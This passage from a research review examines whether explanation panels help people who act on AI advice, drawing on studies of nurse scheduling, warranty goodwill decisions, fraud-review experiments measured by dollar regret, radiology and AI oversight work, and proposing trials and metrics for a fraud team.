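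| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in their decisions, out of 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Rating of the experience (−3 to 3) | 1.94 | 2.06 |
| Share of looking time on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of looking time on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

Only the differences in looking time were statistically significant. In the interviews, 11 participants called the explanations meaningful or useful, and several said they would be more willing to act on the advice. Three did not notice the explanations, and a few found the text too long. The questionnaires on trust and user experience showed no significant benefit.

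Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations replaced some of the participants' own checking. On average, participants spent about 162 seconds looking at the advice, rule violations and schedule in both versions, so they seem to have made time for the explanations by spending less on the schedule. The researchers compare this with the effect of placebo explanations.

This warning is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it. People may have looked less at the schedule because they skipped a check or because the explanation helped them see where to look. The researchers would have needed some clearly bad suggestions to find out which. One participant said that a nursing assistant and a certified nurse have different qualifications and that the schedule did not show this. A good trial could include a suggestion that reduces overstaffing but leaves a shift without a qualified nurse. Researchers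 could then count how many people catch it with and without the explanation.

The study also had too few participants to rule out a real effect on acceptance. The researchers do not report the correlation between people's results in the two versions, but if it was 0.5, the true difference could plausibly range from 0.8 fewer accepted suggestions to 0.9 more.

The part about forecasts gave clearer results. Participants saw the forecasts as a plain line, a line with a band showing the range of likely values, or a line with both the band and a record of past forecasts. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, taking off points for naming wrong days and for missing correct ones. When asked which days needed action, participants scored at least 0.94 with every version. When asked which days had the least certain absence forecast, they scored 0.31 with the band and 0.50 with the band and past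 record.

Most of the mistakes came from looking at the wrong feature of the graph. A wide band means an uncertain forecast, but participants often picked the day on which the band reached its highest or lowest point. They did this even after reading an explanation of the band in the interface. Adding the band also reduced average confidence from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. Lower confidence would be reasonable if people had learned from the band that a forecast was uncertain, but many had misread it, and their confidence had no significant relation to how well they answered.

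Some participants understood the band but still asked what they should do with it. One suggested using it to plan spare staff for days with uncertain absences. Rollwagen and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the band with plain warnings or colours, adding a worked example, and stating a suggested action. They also recommend placing shorter explanations next to the relevant shift, giving reasons for the forecasts as well as the advice, and providing clear ways to override the advice. The system should encourage healthy doubt and take account of staff preferences and fairness when it makes suggestions.

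All the participants came from one hospital, and the invented schedule did not always match their own wards. The study also compared versions with and without explanations that came from the same design process, so it provides no evidence on whether involving the planner made the explanations better or worse.

Rollwagen and colleagues mention one scheduling system that did improve results at work. Shia and colleagues introduced it for 156 nurses and found large reductions in scheduling time and errors. But the system produces complete schedules by itself, and the study compared results before and after its introduction, so its explanations may not have contributed to the improvement.

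### Trust at a car maker

*Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer procedure at BMW. When a car breaks down outside its warranty, the company may still contribute to the repair bill as goodwill. Its rule-based system could settle only about half of 688,879 requests, and human assessors had to decide the rest. A model trained on past decisions can recommend a contribution from 0% to 100%, but staff were reluctant to use it because they couldn't see how it reached its recommendations.

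The researchers identified all the groups with an interest in the system, then chose a kind of explanation and a format for it. They built the explanation, checked it technically and asked the same groups to evaluate it. In a first survey, 36 people rated different kinds of explanation and found nearly all of them useful. The researchers suspect that many respondents had not understood the differences from written descriptions. A second survey of 23 people used more concrete examples, and the clear favourite was a text that lists the factors behind the recommendation.

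The surveys showed that several of the researchers' guesses were wrong. They had expected staff to prefer rules, because the existing system used them, but staff did not, perhaps because they were tired of a rule system that was about ten years old and had grown too complex. The researchers had not foreseen the preference for text over charts. They had also expected managers to want an overview of the whole model, but managers preferred to examine individual cases.

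Participants typically agreed that the explanation increased their trust, that they would follow the recommendation because of it, and that it would help them finish faster, though nobody timed the work. Agreement that they would follow the recommendation is a particularly poor sign of success, since it does not distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. Haas and colleagues warn that greater trust may lead to over-reliance. They also suspect that taking part in the design improved people's attitude to the system. BMW funded the study and employed two of the researchers, although Haas and colleagues state that the company had no role in the study's design or analysis.

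Better decisions would be hard to measure here in any case, because the company never learns whether a customer who received 50% would have stayed loyal with 30%. The model imitates past assessors, so agreement with it would only show that today's assessors decide like earlier ones.

### Three claims about involvement

There is good evidence that involving users reveals misunderstandings. Researchers in copper mining, pulp making and nursing all watched real operators misread a display that its designers presumably thought was clear, and each observation is enough to prove that the problem exists. But much of this evidence comes from testing prototypes, which a team can do without asking operators to help with the design. Joint sessions also showed what users didn't want. The mill's operators rejected the scores, and child welfare workers objected to similar cases. Finding a problem doesn't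 solve it, though, and the note about the uncertainty band didn't help.

The claim that involvement raises satisfaction has weaker support. Screeners and goodwill staff said they liked the explanations, but neither study compared these with explanations developers had designed alone. People may also rate a design more highly because someone asked for their opinion. Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025) provide a little more support in *How to explain it to data scientists?*. They planned explanations using a fixed set of questions for each task, revised the plan after interviewing 12 data scientists at Siemens, and report a significant increase in the plan's quality. But their participants build and maintain models, and may want different things than an operator would.

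None of these studies tested whether involving users improves decisions. The goodwill survey measured attitudes, and the nursing study measured behaviour but not whether each accepted suggestion was good. Involvement could plausibly help, because an operator who mistakes an accuracy range for a target will make bad decisions, and correcting the display should prevent them. It could also do harm if operators ask for quick, reassuring explanations and then check less.

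### A trial that would test the third claim

The fraud team could test its design by randomly assigning orders to three versions of the screen. One would show only the AI's advice, another would add a panel designed by developers alone, and the third would add one designed with analysts. The advice would be the same in all three. Both panels should get the same budget and number of revisions, since otherwise the panel designed with analysts might do better only because more work went into it. Analysts who helped with the design should not take part, because they would know their panel better and might want it to succeed.

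The team would compare analysts' time per order and their accuracy, measured separately for orders the AI got right and orders it got wrong. It could also ask analysts a few factual questions about the panel. If they understood the jointly designed panel better but made no better decisions, the obstacle would be something other than comprehension, perhaps the information itself.

A result in favour of that panel would justify using it, but it would not prove that involvement works in general. One group of analysts might simply have had a good idea. A general test would have to compare many designs of each kind. Suppose panels designed with operators raise accuracy by 2 percentage points more on average, and panels of either kind vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standardised difference is then 1. The earlier formula for the number of people per group, applied to designs, gives

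15.7 / 1² ≈ 16 designs of each kind,

even if researchers test each one on so many operators that they know its effect exactly. Running 32 full design projects would be expensive. A more realistic version would give many small teams the same fraud model and a few weeks each, with analysts available to half of the teams at random.

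## Fitting explanations to the costs, time limits and responsibilities of the job

The laptop order is invented, but the merchant's review queue is real, and researchers have twice tested explanation panels on the professional analysts who work through it. In the first experiment, the risk score made the analysts' decisions worse, and explanations seemed to undo some of that harm. In the second, which was closer to the analysts' actual job, the score helped and the explanations mostly took up time.

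### An experiment in which half the orders were fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues gave three analysts 1,300 past orders from the range of risk scores in which the model's predictions are least certain. For the first 200 orders the analysts saw only the order data, and for the next 200 they saw the risk score as well. For the remaining 900 they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another method of dividing a tree-based model's score among its inputs. They could approve or decline an order but not escalate it. The researchers had chosen the orders so that half were fraudulent.

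| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine orders declined | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

When analysts saw the order data and the score without an explanation, they decided faster, but their accuracy was barely above chance. Adding an explanation raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 points, though not to the level analysts had reached with the order data alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who ran the second experiment, describe this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. Jesus and colleagues used a lenient threshold of p < 0.10, and the only accuracy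 difference that met it was the drop when the score was added to the order data.

The large share of fraud also distorts the comparison. Analysts who are used to a mostly genuine queue will approve most of what they see, and that habit looks terrible when every second order is fraudulent. If a share *q* of orders is fraudulent, then

accuracy = *q* × share of frauds caught + (1 − *q*) × share of genuine orders approved.

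In the merchant's real queue, about 15% of orders are fraudulent. If analysts had caught frauds and declined genuine orders at the same rates there, they would have been right 77% of the time with the data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. Analysts would then have done slightly better with explanations than with the data alone.

The three methods also produced different explanations for the same score. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their listed inputs, so an analyst's idea of why an order looked suspicious depended heavily on which method the developers had picked.

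### Counting mistakes in money

Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same three analysts and showed them orders they had not seen. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate orders, and used 500 orders for each of seven versions of the screen. Two versions were placebos. In one, the panel listed inputs picked at random, and in the other it listed true but useless facts, such as whether the amount contained a 4.

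They also changed the measure of success. Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, whatever the order is worth and whichever way the analyst got it wrong. Percent dollar regret is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. The researchers set its weights using the merchant's data and the analysts' advice:

- Approving a fraudulent order costs 3 times its value. Besides the immediate loss, lax checks can attract more fraudsters and penalties from card processors.
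- Declining a genuine order costs 0.8 times its value. The merchant has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future orders are worth 3 times this one (0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8).
- Approving a genuine order brings in 4 times its value, counting the sale itself and the customer's future orders.

This gives

percent dollar regret = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of genuine orders declined) / (4 × value of all genuine orders).

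(The paper prints the weight for a missed fraud as −3, but its formula adds the losses together, so the weight has to be positive.)

In a batch of ten $100 orders, eight of them genuine, perfect decisions would bring in 8 × $400 = $3,200. Two analysts who each made one mistake would both be 90% accurate, but the one who approved a fraud would lose $300, a regret of 9.4%, while the one who declined a genuine order would lose $80, a regret of 2.5%.

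The weights also imply a rule for deciding. If *p* is the chance that an order is fraudulent, declining it is cheaper when

0.8 × (1 − *p*) < 3 × *p*, which means *p* above 0.8 / 3.8, or about 21%.

To apply this rule, an analyst needs a figure for how often similar orders turn out to be fraud, which feature attribution does not provide.

An analyst who put the chance of fraud on the $900 laptop order at exactly 21% would face an expected loss of about $570 whether they approved or declined it, so escalating it for ten minutes of a senior analyst's time would be well worth the cost. For a $12 order, the expected loss would be under $8, and escalating it would probably cost more than it saved.

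Some of these weights are guesses. The data could not show how often a declined customer pays with another card, so the researchers assumed it happens half the time. They recalculated their results with many other combinations of weights, and no combination produced a significant difference between the seven versions.

### Slower decisions and no measurable gain

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Dollar regret | Seconds per order | Escalated |
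|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| With random inputs | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

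None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, dollar regret or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. SHAP added about 16 seconds per order and TreeInterpreter about 14, both significant increases. LIME added 6 seconds, which was not significant.

The table shows why accuracy is a poor guide here. Someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any version of the screen. If fraudulent and genuine orders had the same average value, that person's dollar regret would be about 13%, higher than the analysts' regret with any version. LIME gave the highest accuracy of the seven versions and also the highest regret, although the differences could be due to chance.

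Explanations did not improve accuracy either, so the new measure is not why their apparent benefit disappeared. The choice of measure matters more for judging the score. The score raised accuracy by 5.6 points, a statistically significant gain, but reduced regret by only 0.6 points, which was not significant. Analysts with the score declined fewer genuine orders, which is the cheaper mistake, but missed about as many frauds as before.

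The times include an assumed ten minutes for every escalated order, and fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. Without this allowance, analysts spent roughly 38 seconds on an order with the score alone, 42 to 49 seconds with a real explanation, and 49 to 53 seconds with a placebo. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts gradually learned to ignore panels that did not help them. These figures are evidence against this, since the analysts saw the placebos last and still took longer with them than with the score alone.

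Explanations made analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They also noticed that something was wrong with the placebo explanations. They were less confident with placebos than with real explanations, and they rated the information on the screen as worse than when they had no explanation, although the order data and score were still there. Yet they did not escalate more orders, and their results were about the same. A merchant that surveyed its analysts would have concluded that the real explanations worked and that LIME worked best.

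### What three analysts and 75 frauds can show

Few experiments resemble the work they study as closely as this one, but it had only three participants. They were the only analysts available, so the results may reflect their particular habits. The slowdown remained in a statistical model that allowed for differences between the analysts.

The analysts also saw the versions in a fixed order, with the data first, then the score, then the explanations. Practice may have contributed to the time saved by the score, but it cannot easily explain why the same people slowed down when explanations were added, because practice usually makes people faster. The cause of the rise in confidence is less certain. Analysts may have become more confident simply by working through more orders, but they were less confident with the placebos, which suggests that the content of the panel had some influence.

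The biggest gap concerns missed fraud. With a fraud rate of 15%, each version contained only about 75 fraudulent orders. Analysts caught about 37 of them with the score alone and 29 with SHAP. The difference could be chance, or it could be a real and expensive loss. Analysts also declined significantly fewer orders with SHAP and LIME than with the score alone, as would be expected if the explanations made them more lenient. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drop in the share of frauds caught, researchers would need about 390 frauds for each version, or some 2,600 orders. At the speeds in the table, reviewing that many orders with the score alone would take about 37 hours of staff time, which a company could pay for far more easily than a university.

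Interviews afterwards showed that the analysts had fewer orders to review in the time available, and felt less pressure, than in their normal work. At least one carefully checked the panel's entries against the order. Analysts might not do this on a busy day, so the slowdown could be smaller at work than in the study.

How much the extra time matters depends on whether the merchant can hire more analysts. Suppose staff time costs $30 an hour and the average order is $100. Sixteen extra seconds then cost 13 cents per order. One percentage point of dollar regret is worth $3.40 per order (1% of 0.85 × $400), so a panel would cover the cost of the extra time if it reduced regret by 0.04 points, which is far too small a change for this experiment to detect. The true threshold is higher, because dollar regret counts revenue and not profit, but it is still small. A merchant that can hire more analysts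 should care much more about mistakes than about the extra time. If it can't, the delay becomes the main problem, because 500 orders take 7.1 hours of staff time with the score alone and 9.3 hours with SHAP.

### Panels that suit the people who build them

The panel in both experiments was a general-purpose tool, not one designed for fraud review. This seems to be common. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Where organisations used explanations at all, the people who looked at them were mostly engineers, who wanted to check what a model had learned and find out why it performed badly on some inputs.

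Three of the eight uses that the researchers list in detail did serve people who work on individual cases: loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. But the organisations compared explanations for these three groups by "completeness", which roughly means that the inputs' contributions add up to the model's output. None of the criteria for the eight uses measured whether anyone made better decisions.

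Interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to other users. The explanations often conflicted with what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern. Some took too long to compute when a person was waiting, and others risked exposing private data. Organisations also had no settled way to decide why they wanted an explanation, and some treated explainability as a formality.

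These interviews are several years old, and many of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that promotes good practice, so the sample was not random. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who work on news recommendation, repeats the finding but does not retest it in other industries. It also cites work by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists often over-trusted and misused the tools. Data scientists are the people these tools suit best, so a fraud analyst with less than a minute per order is unlikely to do better.

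For *Who needs to know what, when?*, Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 researchers, data scientists, designers and managers at one large technology company. A data scientist said that when an explanation names a feature, clients ask whether they can change it, and how knowing about it helps if they can't, as with the number of dependants on a loan application. A product manager had shown business users a LIME chart with percentages. The users found it confusing because the percentages did not add up to the model's stated confidence, and they asked for a short text instead.

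Several interviewees had noticed that people want an explanation mainly when a result surprises them. The fraud team could save time by keeping the panel closed until an analyst asks for it. If analysts opened it on one order in five, and it added 16 seconds each time, the average time added would fall to about 3 seconds per order. However, analysts would still miss the mistakes they share with the AI.

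Dhanorkar and colleagues spoke only to people who build, design or sell these systems, so their account of what clients need is second-hand. Liao and colleagues also collected users' questions second-hand, from designers.

### Time to question the advice

The fraud analysts used the explanations in three ways. One used them to find parts of the order worth checking, but took them seriously only if they kept agreeing with experience. Another stopped using them when they did not make sense, and became much faster as a result. The third read and double-checked them, and expected to get faster as trust grew.

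At work, the analysts' managers would influence that choice. The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that managers often tell them what to prioritize, and that the priority changes with the client and the season. Speed may matter more than usual during Black Friday sales, for example, so an explanation that takes 15 seconds to read could slow analysts down too much then, even if it is useful in other months.

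A hospital study suggests that using AI advice properly can take a lot of time. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, where AI tools helped diagnose breast and lung cancer and assess bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came without explanations, which left radiologists in all three departments less certain.

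Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer consistently worked the AI's results into their final judgements. They questioned each result and related it to their own reasoning, which took a lot of effort when they were already overstretched. Radiologists in the other two departments regularly ignored the results or accepted them without much thought.

The tools gave no reasons in any of the departments, so explanations cannot account for the difference between departments. The effort radiologists put into questioning the results might account for it, but the departments also differed in the disease, the tool and the consequences of a mistake. The study is evidence about how radiologists used AI, but does not establish that lung cancer diagnoses became more accurate.

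The fraud analysts mostly suggested ways to save effort. They wanted explanations they could easily check against the order or their team's usual practice. They also wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been, and one asked for all the important facts in a single window, without scrolling. The experiment did not test any of these ideas.

### Authority to override and responsibility for mistakes

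An analyst who learns from an explanation that a recommendation is wrong also needs permission to act on that knowledge. People in business settings seem to care more about having this permission than about explanations. *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) studies AI agents, software that plans and carries out several steps of a task. All three researchers work at SAP, which sells business software.

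In one study, 22 professionals, including developers and product owners, ranked eight qualities of AI agents. Human control came first, with 65% placing it in their top three, compared with 40% for transparency and explanation. Most wanted a person to confirm critical decisions and be able to override the agent. On transparency, more chose the ability to verify the agent's actions (75%) than clear reasoning (60%). In interviews, people said that detailed explanations matter for high-stakes tasks and for beginners, but that experienced users increasingly want speed once they trust the system.

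The researchers then ran an experiment in which 107 people repeatedly chose between two mock screens for an agent that helps a logistics employee load trucks.

| Change to the screen | Effect on the chance that people chose it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full display of progress, next steps, data sources and reasoning | +37.8 points | 31.9 to 41.9 |
| Warning on low-confidence recommendations | +22.5 points | 15.9 to 28.2 |
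| Button to pause or stop the agent | +5.1 points | 0.0 to 10.1 |

People in the survey ranked control first, but a pause button barely affected which screen people chose in the experiment. They may not think of a pause button as control, since interviewees mostly described control as having the final say over important decisions. The full display combined reasoning with other information, including a progress report, so it may have been popular more for the progress report than for the explanation.

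The randomised comparison measured which screen people wanted. Nobody loaded a truck, so the comparison provides no evidence about which screen would lead to better decisions. The warning was meant to represent accountability, but it did not specify who would be held responsible for a badly loaded truck.

Who is responsible for mistakes can influence how an operator uses an AI's advice. Matschak and colleagues found that people who held the AI more responsible also accepted more of its wrong advice, although this does not prove that one caused the other. An organisation can change who answers for mistakes without changing the explanation.

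How managers count mistakes may matter even more. Suppose an analyst using the merchant's weights thinks a $100 order has a 40% chance of being fraudulent. Approving it has an expected cost of 0.4 × $300 = $120, and declining it has an expected cost of 0.6 × $80 = $48, so the analyst should decline. But an analyst rewarded for accuracy should approve the order, because it is more likely to be genuine than fraudulent. One whose manager complains only about missed fraud should decline almost everything. An explanation that helped these two analysts estimate the chance of fraud perfectly would not change their incentives, so they would use the better estimates to pursue the wrong target.

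### Finding out whether a decision was right

The fraud analysts said that feedback was one important difference between the experiment and their job. At work, they periodically hear how well they are doing overall and see specific orders they got wrong. In the experiment they got no feedback on their results, so they could not learn which explanations deserved attention.

In fraud review, though, feedback on outcomes arrives late and only for some cases, as Deng (2026) points out in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* Analysts who hear about the frauds they missed but not about the customers they wrongly turned away will come to think that declining is always safe.

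Deng proposes that people regularly audit samples of cases, and that a company automate a type of decision only while recent audits provide enough evidence that the automation is safe. The audits take up analysts' time that could otherwise go to ordinary reviews. In a simulation on one public dataset, with no change in fraud patterns, the method automated 84.4% of decisions but still left people with a workload equal to 24.1% of all cases. The two figures add up to more than 100%, presumably because people also checked some of the automated decisions.

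The fraud team could apply the same idea to orders that analysts decline. If the team handled 500 orders a day and declined 17% of them, the rate in the experiment with the score alone, it would decline 85 a day. Re-examining one in 20 of these, at ten minutes each, would take a senior analyst about 40 minutes a day. After a month the team would have about 85 checked cases, enough to show analysts roughly how often they turn away genuine customers.

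People also want to see that their own feedback has an effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. As part of their job, the tutors read conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and commented on at least five conversations a week. They checked the AI's work afterwards rather than using its advice to decide cases, but other people with long review queues would recognise their complaints.

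Six of the eight tutors called the work repetitive in the first workshop, and all eight did in the second. They were unsure what the AI was supposed to do, and one tutor noticed that they had treated the same thing as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another. Most of all, they did not know whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before applying them, and used them only once, in week nine, to revise the AI's instructions.

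At the same time, the researchers improved the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save difficult ones, share them with colleagues, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. Seven of the eight tutors liked choosing which conversations to review. In questionnaires, seven reported a greater sense of mastery and one reported no change. But at the end, all eight were still unsure whether their work mattered.

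Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for the missing link between what overseers do and how the system behaves. This is a reasonable reading of what the tutors said, and it is consistent with the pulp-mill operators' view that they would give feedback only if the system used it. But with eight people, no comparison group and several changes made at once, the study cannot measure the effect of any single change. It also did not examine whether the tutors became better at noticing the AI's mistakes.

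### What to settle before designing the panel

Only the two fraud experiments measured how explanations affected decisions at work. The other studies describe what people do, want or complain about, and none varied a time target or a rule about responsibility to see how decisions changed. They are still useful for deciding what a trial should track.

*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in businesses, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure, or at least to state openly as an assumption. It reports that rate alongside the amount of checking required and the running cost of a particular arrangement of people and AI. The fraud team could do the same, after settling a few questions that can't be resolved by explaining the AI.

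| Condition | Question for the fraud team | What to track |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long may an analyst spend on an order of a given value? | Seconds per order, including senior analysts' time |
| Cost of mistakes | How much worse is an approved fraud than a declined customer? | Dollar regret, and the share of frauds caught |
| Authority | Which recommendations can an analyst reject without asking anyone? | How often analysts reject advice, and how often they are right |
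| Feedback | Who re-examines declined orders, and how many? | Days until an analyst learns the outcome |
| Responsibility | Who answers for a mistake when the analyst followed the AI, and when they did not? | Whether analysts follow the AI more after a manager criticises them for overriding it |

The team should first collect these figures on the existing screen, through both a busy and a quiet period. If analysts already reject good advice because they fear blame for missed fraud, or accept bad advice because they have only 40 seconds per order, changing the target will be cheaper than building a panel and more likely to work.
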